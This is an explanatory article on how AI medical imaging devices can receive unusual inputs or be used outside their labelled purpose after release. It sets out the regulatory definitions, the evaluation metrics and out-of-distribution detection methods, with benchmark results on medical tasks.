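# Detecting unusual inputs and improper use in AI medical devices after release

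## What can go wrong after an AI medical device is released, and what can a monitor see?

An AI medical device is software, alone or inside a piece of equipment, that uses a trained model for a medical purpose and that regulators treat as a medical device. A typical one takes a chest X-ray, scores it for each of several findings and marks the suspicious area for the radiologist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* put the total at 1,614 in September 2026, none of them based on generative AI. Most are in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the list is incomplete because the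 agency identifies devices mainly by AI-related terms in their public documents.

A device's intended use is the task, patients, inputs and users for which a regulator authorised it, as stated in its labelling. The FDA checks, among other things, whether the maker's studies suit that use, so the maker need not show that the device is accurate outside it. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) describes Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that detects ten findings on frontal chest X-rays. It was trained on 262,445 images of adults, and its European certificate covers patients aged 14 and over. Many labels are vaguer about age. *Study: AI-enabled pediatric medical devices rare, limited to few clinical areas* (Craven, 2026) reports that Zapotoczny and colleagues reviewed 952 US submissions and found a specific paediatric indication in 42 (4.4%),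 an all-ages label in 102, and no age at all in 565 (59.3%). A label that gives no age cannot be turned into a simple rule for excluding children.

The model in an AI medical device usually stays the same after review. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, and that a maker who wants to change it generally has to file again. Investigators warn in Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) that a model that kept learning in the clinic could diverge from the version the agency reviewed. In 2022 Congress authorised another route, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the maker sets out future changes and the tests they must pass. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such update, to the lung-disease device Fibresolve, in which the retrained version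 had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) summarises a research letter by Dabek and colleagues, who found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). Makers of the other 751 can still file to change them.

Scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations change over time and differ between sites, as FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* points out, and data unlike any used in developing the model can lead to unexpected outputs. *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Siontis, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a commentary without new data, adds that changes in clinical workflow and computer infrastructure may also reduce accuracy after release.

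### Four events at one chest X-ray device

Suppose a hospital uses a chest X-ray device whose label limits it to patients aged 14 and over, and the software works exactly as it did at review.

A model that scores ten chest findings can receive a knee image if somebody chooses the wrong examination code and the hospital's image router forwards the file. The model will return ten scores for any grid of pixels unless a check stops it, and none of those scores indicates that the image is not a chest. The knee image is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning a single input unlike the data on which the maker developed and validated the device. Subtler cases may do more harm because the result looks plausible. Agarwal and colleagues show the X-ray of a ten-year-old with a history of Ewing sarcoma (a bone cancer) in a rib. The program marked the right place with a score of 73 out of 100, but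 labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule, the closest findings it could report.

Some months later, the hospital takes over a neighbouring hospital's intensive-care unit, and bedside images rise from a tenth of the total to half. The maker tested the device on images of this kind, so only the proportions are new. This is a distribution shift, a change in the mix of inputs over time or between sites. It can occur even when no single input looks unusual.

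Improper use is any use outside the intended use or the instructions, whether by mistake, by choice or by automatic routing. An example is running a nine-year-old's chest X-ray through a device meant for adults. How much accuracy suffers depends heavily on the child's age. Agarwal and colleagues ran the Lunit program on 958 images of children aged 2 to 14, using the threshold meant for adults. Among images without a relevant finding, it wrongly flagged 26% for ages 2 to 6 and just under 10% for ages 7 to 14. They suspect the cause is the thymus, a gland whose shadow in small children can look like an enlarged heart. Lunit appears among the paper's affiliations, though the paper states that the company had no part in the design or the analysis. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin and colleagues (2022) tested adult software on 2,273 images of patients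 up to 18, and it caught 67.2% of abnormal images. The figure rose to 86.4% when they excluded enlarged hearts and children aged two or under.

Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies of this kind, and all but two reported a loss of performance. The models detected 68–100% of lung nodules in adults but only 26–68% in children. Most of the studies used selective or single-centre groups of patients, so the size of the loss is less certain than its direction.

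In the fourth event, a doctor accepts every output without reading it, although the instructions require a doctor to check each one. The images are unaffected, the patients are adults, the mix is stable and the scores are ordinary. The improper use is in how the doctor handles the result. Only a record of what the doctor opened, changed and signed could show this. Even in that record, agreement with the device is weak evidence of improper use, since a careful doctor will also agree with an accurate device most of the time.

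These events overlap. The knee image is both improper use and an OOD input. A toddler's chest image may also be both, but a 13-year-old boy's chest can look like an adult's, in which case only his date of birth shows that the use is improper. An image from an adult with a rare implant is within the labeled use but may still register as unusual in any pixel-based check. If a new children's ward sends all its images to the device, the individual cases of improper use add up to a distribution shift.

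No single detector catches all of these problems. An input gate, which accepts or rejects each case before the device gives a result, can catch the knee image. But a gate that judges each bedside image by itself will pass them all, so detecting the change at the new intensive-care unit requires a stream monitor, which computes a statistic over many cases and raises an alarm when it leaves its expected range. Both usually depend on reference data, the cases that define normal. For the child, comparing the recorded age with the device's label is enough if the recorded age is correct and the label states an age limit. Detecting unread outputs requires usage logs.

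### Mistake, choice and what the maker could expect

Device standards sort improper use by what the user meant to do and by what the maker could foresee. The International Electrotechnical Commission's usability standard, IEC 62366-1 (IEC, 2020), divides all use into normal and abnormal. Normal use consists of correct use and use errors, so a person who makes a mistake may still be using the device normally. Use errors are unintentional, such as forgetting a step, overlooking a warning or misunderstanding the screen. Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the maker has no further reasonable way to control through the user interface. The standard gives recklessness, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information as examples.

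The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, including software, introduced a definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse (ISO, 2019). It covers use that the maker did not intend but "which can result from readily predictable human behaviour", as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation. Such misuse may be deliberate or accidental. The Johner Institute considers it foreseeable that a patient would share single-use lancets with the family, but not that a surgeon would try out a general-purpose disposable scalpel in experimental micro-neurosurgery. It also holds that an act that has happened once should count as foreseeable from then on. On that reading, if a device's logs show even a single case of improper use, the maker has to consider that use in its risk analysis.

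Deliberate off-label use, in which a doctor knowingly applies the device to a patient or purpose outside its intended use, is hard to place in either scheme. Doctors usually do this because they believe the patient will be better off. The term comes from medicines, and a writer at the Johner Institute had not seen it in official documents on devices. He would class such use as abnormal use within reasonably foreseeable misuse, and *Begin Your Risk Analysis with Intended Use and Foreseeable Misuse* classifies off-label purposes the same way. Both are commentators' interpretations. According to Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating*, the FDA has no category of normal use and instead uses the terms correct use, use error and abnormal use.

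The nine-year-old's image could fall under any of these headings. A radiographer who picks the adult protocol by accident commits a use error. A paediatrician who has no children's tool and sends the image on purpose uses the device off-label. If the department has switched off an age warning, that is abnormal use. If the router forwards every chest image regardless of age, nobody made a decision about this child, so definitions that depend on a user's intention hardly apply. In each case the device's log shows the same entry, a chest image from a nine-year-old. Software can find that entry, but a person has to investigate why the image was sent to the device.

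### What leaves a trace, and when

Siontis and colleagues propose that hospitals monitor inputs, outputs and data quality, and collect structured feedback from clinicians, who may notice errors that automated checks miss. These sources of evidence differ most in how soon they become available.

| What a monitor can observe | Examples | When it exists | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Pixels, sharpness, noise | Before the result | Knee image, distribution shift |
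| Metadata (data stored with the image) | Age, body part, scanner model | Before the result | Child, knee image, distribution shift |
| Outputs | Scores, share of images flagged | With the result | Distribution shift |
| User actions | Result opened, changed, overruled | Minutes to days later | Outputs accepted unread |
| Later diagnoses | CT scan, biopsy, final report | Days to years later, or never | Whether the device was right |

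Only later diagnoses can establish whether the device was right, and they are the hardest evidence to get. Some diseases take months to become apparent. Patients with suspicious X-rays go on to have CT scans, but those whose X-rays the device and the doctor both judged normal go home, so missed disease tends to go unrecorded. Other patients are treated elsewhere, or their diagnoses are recorded as free text in a system that isn't linked to the device. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the X-rays dated from January 2021 to April 2022, and the team accessed the data between February and June 2023. A radiologist then reread all 958 images using laboratory results, CT scans and clinical histories, and reviewed every disagreement with the original report with a colleague. Few hospitals could do that every month, so most monitors use the earlier traces to infer whether the device was right.

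### How to count hits and false alarms

The same few measures describe how well a device detects disease and how well a detector finds unusual inputs. We can define them using Agarwal and colleagues' results at the adult threshold.

| | Relevant finding present | No relevant finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 175 | 134 | 309 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 624 | 649 |
| Total | 200 | 758 | 958 |

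Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the device flags, here 175 of 200, or 87.5%. Specificity is the share of normal images that it does not flag, here 624 of 758, or 82.3%. The remaining 17.7% of normal images are false positives. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged images that are abnormal, here 175 of 309, or 56.6%.

The same arithmetic applies to a detector of unusual inputs, with "unusual input" in place of "relevant finding", but the proportions differ because unusual inputs are usually rare. If a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity checked 10,000 images, of which 100 were unusual, it would catch about 88 of the unusual images. It would also flag about 1,750 of the 9,900 normal ones, so fewer than one in twenty flags would be correct. Positive predictive value therefore means little without the proportion of unusual inputs in the test.

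Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. When Agarwal and colleagues raised it from 15 to 44.5, specificity rose to 92.4% and sensitivity fell to 80.0%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The Lunit program reached 0.94 on the children's images. A program with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold a clinic needs.

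The false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity addresses that weakness. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the abnormal cases, then counts how many normal ones it also flags. In the table, this would mean catching 190 of the 200 abnormal images instead of 175. The threshold would have to drop below 15, so the false-positive rate would be at least 17.7%. Some papers on OOD detection count normal inputs as the positives instead. The rate is then the share of unusual inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones.

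Four more terms describe a monitor at work. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases, days or batches that the monitor flags, so a rate of 1% can mean one false alarm per hundred normal images or one per hundred normal days. Coverage is the share of all anomalies or improper uses that the monitor catches. It can be far below the sensitivity measured in a test, because the test contains only the kinds of anomaly that somebody thought to include. The answer rate is the share of submitted cases for which the device still gives a result after its input gate (some papers also call this coverage). Agarwal and colleagues excluded 42 of their first 1,000 images by eye for poor quality, as an input gate would. This corresponds to an answer rate of 95.8%, and their accuracy figures apply only to the images they kept. Run length is the number of readings before a stream monitor raises an alarm.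 It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. With one reading a day, independent days and a false-alarm rate of 1% of days, the average run length without any change is 100 days.

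## How does a device recognise a single input it was not built for?

An input gate computes an outlier score for each case and compares it with a threshold. Methods differ in how they compute the score and what they need to do so. A hospital can run the simplest methods on any device, because they use only the image. Others need numbers from inside the device's model, or several trained copies of that model.

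### Far and near inputs

The difficulty depends largely on how much the input differs from the development data. A far OOD input shows the wrong thing altogether, such as a knee image sent to a chest X-ray device. A near OOD input, such as the nine-year-old's chest X-ray, comes from the right kind of examination but involves a scanner, age group or disease that the development data lacked.

Researchers draw the line between near and far inputs in different places. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks for these detectors, includes a classifier that separates brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition. For this classifier, it counts scans of the heart or abdomen as far, and scans of brains with strokes or large tumours as near. Brain scans from a scanner model held back from training go into a separate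 "covariate-shifted" group, because the image looks different but the classifier's two possible answers still apply. CT scans of the same brains count as near, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) treats a change of imaging type as far. A detection rate for "near" inputs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the testers put in that group.

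Inputs close to what a device was built for are usually harder to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a preprint mostly by FDA staff, reports catching about 98% of images that were not chest X-rays, but 89% of children's chest X-rays. In the second test, the method also flagged 11% of the adult images. The children ranged from infants to 18-year-olds, so some of their X-rays looked much like an adult's. In pathology, *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) similarly reports almost perfect detection of slides from its "very far" group and weaker results for most of the "far" ones.

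### Image quality and pixel statistics

An image-quality check tests whether the picture is sharp, well exposed and complete. One common measure of sharpness is the variance of the Laplacian. To compute the Laplacian at each pixel, the software adds up the four neighbouring values and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is close to zero in smooth areas and far from zero at edges. A blurred image has weak edges, so the results vary little across it, and the check flags any image whose variance falls below a threshold. Alternatively, radiographers can label a few thousand images as adequate or inadequate, and a developer can train a small classifier on them.

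Neither version needs access to the device's model, but both assume that the defects people notice are also the ones that make the device fail. Both will accept a sharp, well-exposed image of a knee even if the device was not built to analyse knees.

Zamzmi and colleagues found that the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of pixel values, along with measures of local texture, were inadequate for telling chest X-rays from other medical images. Shuffling all the pixels of a chest X-ray would turn it into noise without changing the first four statistics, because none of them depends on where a pixel sits. Texture measures count how often two grey levels occur side by side, so they capture a little of the arrangement but not where in the picture a pattern lies. Chests and knees both consist of bright bone, grey soft tissue and dark background, so their statistics overlap, and a device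 that only flags images outside the usual range of brightness and contrast for chest X-rays could miss a knee X-ray.

Simple features can still be useful in some settings. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that because hospitals acquire medical images under standard conditions, separating photographs of the retina from other images may be fairly easy, and it examines whether deep learning is justified for that task. Gutbrod and colleagues also cite earlier work on 3D scans in which methods based on pixel intensities did about as well as methods using the deeper layers of a network. Both are compatible with the finding of Zamzmi and colleagues if the unusual images in those cases differ from the expected ones mainly in brightness or colour, since a knee differs from a chest mainly in how its parts are arranged.

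### Why a model can be confident about a meaningless image

The next group of methods uses the device's own output. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the simplest score of this kind, the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the most likely class. The gate flags a case if this score is low. The method needs only the class probabilities, and it assumes that the model is less confident about unusual inputs than about normal ones.

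Those probabilities can be badly misleading if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a model that recognises handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The score still had an AUROC of 0.90 for telling noise from digits, because the model was usually even more confident about real digits. The method depends on this gap in confidence between normal and unusual inputs, and a seemingly strict threshold, such as 90%, could let most of the noise through.

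This happens partly because the probabilities must add up to 1 and no class stands for "none of these". The exponential also turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 67%. If all three are multiplied by five, to 10, 5 and 0, the probability rises to 99%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something like this growth is almost unavoidable in ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network of these units divides the possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. If an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the logits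 change linearly, the gap between the largest and the rest keeps widening, and the top probability approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting input under a mild condition on the weights. Hein and colleagues note that the proof doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum.

A classifier can be more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues trained one to recognise surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, then tested it on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average probability was 79% for the familiar images and 94% for the robotic ones. In this experiment, a check that flags low-confidence images would stop many familiar images before it stopped the robotic ones.

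Failure can be harder to notice in a device that scores each chest finding separately. If a knee image gets a low score for every finding, the output looks like that of a normal chest examination.

### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep information that softmax discards. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 and logits of 12, 11 and 10 both give a top probability of 67%. The energy score is different in the two cases. In its basic form it is

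E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

which gives −2.41 for the first set and −12.41 for the second. Training a classifier tends to push the energy of the training images down, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. To set the threshold, the developer picks a value that accepts a large share of normal cases, such as 95%. Liu and colleagues illustrate the gain with two photographs given to a model trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The confidence was 1.00 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which are almost indistinguishable. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

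The gate needs the raw logits, so the maker can compute the energy, but a hospital whose device shows only a score or a marked area can't. The method also inherits a weakness of the classifier and misses an unusual input that strongly activates one class. In the fivefold example above, inflating the logits lowers the energy from −2.41 to −10.01, which makes the input look more normal.

### Distances between features

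Just before the logits, a network produces a longer list of numbers, often several hundred, called features, which summarise the image for the final decision. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that unusual inputs are easier to detect from the features than from the probabilities. The gate compares a new image's features with those of the reference data, so it needs access to the inside of the model. A hospital without that access can measure distances between features from a separate network, but the gate will then respond to what that network encodes, which may differ from what affects the device.

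Ordinary distance ignores the fact that features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For an image with features x, and reference data with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (a table of how much each feature varies and how closely each pair moves together), it is

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Suppose a model has only two features. One rises with the width of the ribcage and the other with the height of the lungs. (Real features rarely have such a clear meaning.) In the reference data, after rescaling, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, because broad chests are usually tall as well. For an image with values a and b, the formula then becomes

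D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

| Image | Features (a, b) | Ordinary distance from the mean | D² | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chest | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.21 | 2.05 |
| Broad, short chest | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3.8 / 0.19 = 20 | 4.47 |

By ordinary distance, the broad, short chest is only half as far from the mean as the large one. Each of its values is unremarkable, but the combination almost never occurs. If the features follow a two-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the share of normal images with a squared distance D² above t is exp(−t/2). A gate that accepts 99% of normal images would set its threshold at D = 3.03. The large chest passes, since about 12% of normal images lie at least as far out. The gate flags the broad, short one, because only about one normal image in 22,000 lies that far out.

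When the model has several classes, Lee and colleagues compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them, and use the distance to the nearest class. They assume that the features of each class are Gaussian with the same covariance. They argue that a softmax classifier gives probabilities of the same form as a model built on that assumption, which makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a later refinement that first scales every feature list to length 1 so that the data fit the assumption better.

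The formula also requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which often does not exist. There is no inverse when some combination of features never varies in the reference data, for instance because there are more features than reference images. *Igeood* (2022) notes that software then substitutes a pseudo-inverse. This gives such a combination no weight, so the gate misses an input that is unusual only in that respect. One remedy is the Residual method, which Gutbrod and colleagues tested among others. It uses only the combinations that vary least and measures how far the new image is from zero along them.

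Cosine similarity is simpler. It compares the direction of the new feature list with that of the reference mean, using the formula

cos(x, μ) = (x · μ) / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that an image's features point in the same direction as the reference mean, and the gate flags images with low values. This method needs no covariance matrix and doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution, but it does assume that the features of normal images point in roughly the same direction. It also ignores the length of the feature vector, so if the reference mean is (1, 1), an image with features (10, 10) scores 1, however extreme those values are.

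Both of these scores summarise the normal cases by one or more averages. The nearest-neighbour method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) instead keeps every reference case. The software scales each feature list to length 1, measures the distance from the new image to every reference image, and uses the distance to the k-th closest as the score. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) explains how to set the threshold from the reference data. With 1,000 reference images and a target false-alarm rate of 1% of normal cases, the software computes the same score for each reference image, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the 990th as the threshold.

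The nearest-neighbour method allows normal cases to form groups of any shape, provided the reference data include enough examples of each group. The image of the adult with a rare implant may have no close neighbours, and the gate would then flag it even though it is permitted. Errors in the reference data can instead make the gate pass images it should flag. If k is 5 and eight knee images were included in the reference set by mistake, the next knee image will probably have five close neighbours and pass.

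All three distances can miss a change in something the network does not use. In the gallbladder videos, Gutbrod and colleagues found that smoke often appeared away from the instrument. The classifier relied mostly on the area around the instrument, so the smoke barely altered the features. They suggest that smoke would have had more effect on a model trained to recognise organs.

One response is to add up Mahalanobis distances from several layers, as Lee and colleagues also propose, because early layers respond to basic properties such as edges and colours. In the benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, this made a new microscope or stain much easier to detect but helped much less with a new tumour type from the same laboratory and scanner.

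### Reconstruction error

Another approach is to train a network on normal images only, with the sole task of compressing an image into a short code and rebuilding it. Such a network is called an autoencoder. For an image x with n pixels and a rebuilt version x̂, the score is the average squared difference:

error = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

An autoencoder trained on normal chest images should rebuild chests well and anything else badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unusual input. Training it requires a large set of normal images but no access to the device, since the autoencoder is a separate model. Developers can instead add a decoder to the device's own network. Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector of this second kind, which beat the maximum softmax probability on some tasks but not all.

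Averaging the error across the image hides small abnormalities. A nodule 12 pixels across covers about 0.2% of a 256 by 256 pixel image, so the average error barely changes even if the autoencoder erases the nodule completely. The assumption that unusual inputs reconstruct poorly can also fail for simple images. A nearly blank image has little detail to get wrong, so the autoencoder may reconstruct it better than a real chest image.

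### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task from different random starting points. They should agree on cases like those in the training data, where the data determine the answer, and may differ elsewhere. If M models give the scores p₁ to p_M, with an average of p̄, one measure of disagreement is their variance:

V = (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²

If five models all give a chest X-ray a score of 0.5 for pneumonia, the variance is 0, which suggests a familiar but ambiguous case. If they instead give 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.128, and the gate can flag the image.

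Normally only the maker can use this method, because it requires training and running the model several times. Dropout is a substitute that needs less computation and switches off random parts of one network on each run. Gutbrod and colleagues tested a version that averages the logits over the runs and calculates confidence from the result. It performed almost exactly like the ordinary maximum softmax probability.

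Ensembles miss inputs on which all the models make the same mistake, which may well happen because the models usually share training data and design. For example, if the models were all trained on adults and all read a toddler's thymus as an enlarged heart, they will agree with one another. Hein and colleagues state that ensembles and dropout cannot be used for OOD detection at all, citing earlier work on a medical diagnosis task. They make this claim in passing and do not test it themselves, so it is weak evidence against ensembles in general.

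### Training on known outliers

If a maker can guess what will go wrong, it can train the detector on examples, which can greatly improve detection. Zamzmi and colleagues tried to detect CT slices in the wrong plane. Using features from an autoencoder trained without plane labels, they caught 1.4% of the wrong slices. With features from a network trained on labelled examples of both right and wrong planes, they caught 98%, but also flagged 15% of the correct slices. The wrong slices in the test were of the same two kinds as those in training, so the test did not measure how the detector would handle other errors, such as a scan of the wrong organ.

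*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) helps explain the limitation by analysing a version of the energy method in which training lowers the energy of normal images and raises that of known outliers. The paper proves that, in the ideal case, the resulting score is equivalent to that of a two-class classifier separating the normal training images from those particular outliers. A detector trained to separate chest X-rays from knee and hand X-rays can therefore succeed by checking for ribs, and it would then accept a child's chest X-ray, which also has ribs. The maker cannot collect every possible outlier because, according to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), there are "infinitely many".

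Training on a broad collection of outliers can still help a detector recognise new ones. Liu and colleagues trained their energy detector with a very large, varied set of web images and tested it on six other image collections. With the detector set to accept 95% of normal images, the share of unusual images it accepted fell from 33% to 3% on average. Hein and colleagues trained with artificial noise as the outliers, which also lowered the model's confidence on unrelated photographs. Both studies used everyday photographs and digits, and most of the test images differed obviously from the normal ones. The results are therefore encouraging for clear mismatches such as knee images, but less so for subtler changes such as a new scanner or age group.

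Changing the model's structure has the same limitation. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the known ones, and proves that this prevents the arbitrarily high confidence that Hein and colleagues described. The guarantee covers only inputs far from the training data, and a child's chest X-ray may be close to it.

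### What happens to a flagged case

Once the gate flags a case, the device can refuse to give a result, show the result with a warning, or refer the case to a person.

Refusing to give a result suits inputs that are far from what the device was built for. Ten chest scores for an image of a knee, for example, have no value. Refusal lowers the share of images that get an answer. The device's message also has to state clearly that it did not analyse the image, because a doctor could easily read an empty result as "no findings". If the device sorts the radiologist's worklist by urgency, a refused case should at least keep its original place in the queue, or it may wait behind every image that the device did analyse.

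A warning lets the device keep answering at the same rate, and it makes more sense for near inputs, such as the image from a new scanner, where the result may well be right. The warning only works if the doctor reads it, and people will learn to click past it if the gate raises many false alarms.

Referral gives someone the job of finding out what is wrong, and the number of unnecessary referrals depends on the false-alarm rate. In a department that processes 500 normal images a day, a gate that flags 5% of them creates 25 unnecessary referrals daily. If a radiologist reads every image anyway, a referral may only prompt a closer look. Referral matters more where the device's result determines whether or when anyone looks at the image.

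A gate can combine these responses with two thresholds, refusing the most extreme cases and attaching a warning to those between the thresholds. Recording which check each case failed also helps, because different failures need different fixes. A radiographer can correct a wrong examination code in a minute, whereas a run of blurred images may mean that the X-ray detector needs repair.

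## How well do single-case detectors perform on medical data and in clinics?

The main benchmarks for these detectors use research models trained by the testers, so they can rank the methods but don't measure how often a product on sale would reject a case. For released devices, the most useful figures come from programs that screen retinal photographs for diabetic damage. These programs reject images they cannot read, and several clinics have counted the rejections.

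### Twenty-four methods on three medical tasks

Gutbrod and colleagues built OpenMIBOOD from 14 datasets. They trained three classifiers and ran 24 detection methods on each. None of the methods requires retraining the classifier.

| Classifier's task | Normal test images | Covariate-shifted group | Near group | Far group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise dividing cells in slides of breast tumours | 251 | Two other scanners | Six other tumour types, from people and dogs | Cervical cells and breast needle samples, with other stains |
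| Recognise instruments in gallbladder surgery | 427 | Medium or heavy smoke | Other instruments, bowel surgery, robotic surgery on pigs | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on brain MRI | 181 | Another scanner, another MRI setting | Strokes, large tumours, CT scans | Heart and abdomen |

The table below gives AUROCs for near inputs, except in the "Normal flagged" column, which gives the false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity, averaged over the three tasks. The paper's definition describes the opposite rate, but each of its percentages corresponds to a whole number of normal test images, which suggests they are false-positive rates. The last column comes from a classifier that sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 classes.

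| Method | Tumour cells | Surgery | Brain MRI | Medical average | Normal flagged | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 12% | 0.54 |
| ViM (features and energy combined) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 49% | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 51% | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 63% | 0.71 |
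| SCALE (energy after rescaling the features) | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 79% | 0.81 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 92% | 0.76 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 92% | 0.76 |

On the medical tasks, the two simplest output-based scores performed at about chance level. ViM ranked second of the 24 methods, yet it would wrongly flag 49% of normal images, or about 245 a day in a department with 500 normal images daily. The top-ranked method would still raise about 60 false alarms a day.

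Even the winner's average of 0.96 is probably too optimistic for an unusual input of a new kind. The method sets each layer's weight using a validation sample that includes images from every near group in the test. Gutbrod and colleagues call its results potentially misleading because it depends heavily on changes in basic appearance. On five of the seven near sets of tumour cells, it reached an AUROC of about 0.99 or more and flagged only 1–2% of normal images. On the two sets of new tumour types from the same laboratory and scanner, the AUROC was only 0.72 and 0.74, and catching 95% of the unusual cells meant flagging 84% and 87% of the normal ones.

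The false-alarm rates are also based on normal images from very few sources. All 427 normal surgery frames come from a single operation, and the 251 normal cell images come from five slides. Frames from another patient's operation could give quite different rates.

Far inputs were sometimes harder to detect than near ones. In the brain MRI test, the first four methods in the table perfectly separated heart and abdominal scans from brain scans. In the surgery test, however, AUROC fell from 0.81 for near inputs to 0.55 for far ones with ViM, and from 0.76 to 0.51 with the one-layer Mahalanobis distance.

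### Do rankings from everyday photographs carry over?

Detector rankings on photographs largely don't carry over to medical images. Of the 24 methods, SCALE was the best on photographs at detecting unusual inputs that resemble the training data, but it came tenth on the medical tasks. The multi-layer Mahalanobis distance ranked second to last on photographs but first on medical images. A manufacturer that picked a method from the photograph rankings could easily end up with one that hardly works on its device.

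Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and that medical classifiers have fewer classes, so the features of normal images form tighter groups, which helps methods that measure distance. They leave the exact reasons to further research. Weak classifiers may also contribute. Their F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value, were only 0.74 to 0.82, and a classifier that is often wrong on normal images is a poor basis for a method that relies on its confidence.

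A detector's performance depends on its settings as well as its method. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) retunes the detectors on each benchmark before comparing them, because researchers developed and tuned most of them on photographs. This makes the comparison fairer, but the paper uses the same three medical classifiers as OpenMIBOOD, so it can't show whether the ranking holds for other models.

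### Older and newer tests

OpenMIBOOD's mixed results are consistent with earlier findings. The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD), which began in 2020, used brain MRI scans of healthy adults and abdominal CT scans as its normal cases. Its unusual cases had artificial damage or diseases absent from the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues summarise the results by saying that performance varied greatly with the type of anomaly and that no method was robust enough for immediate use in clinics. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also found that some methods' performance changed drastically between tasks.

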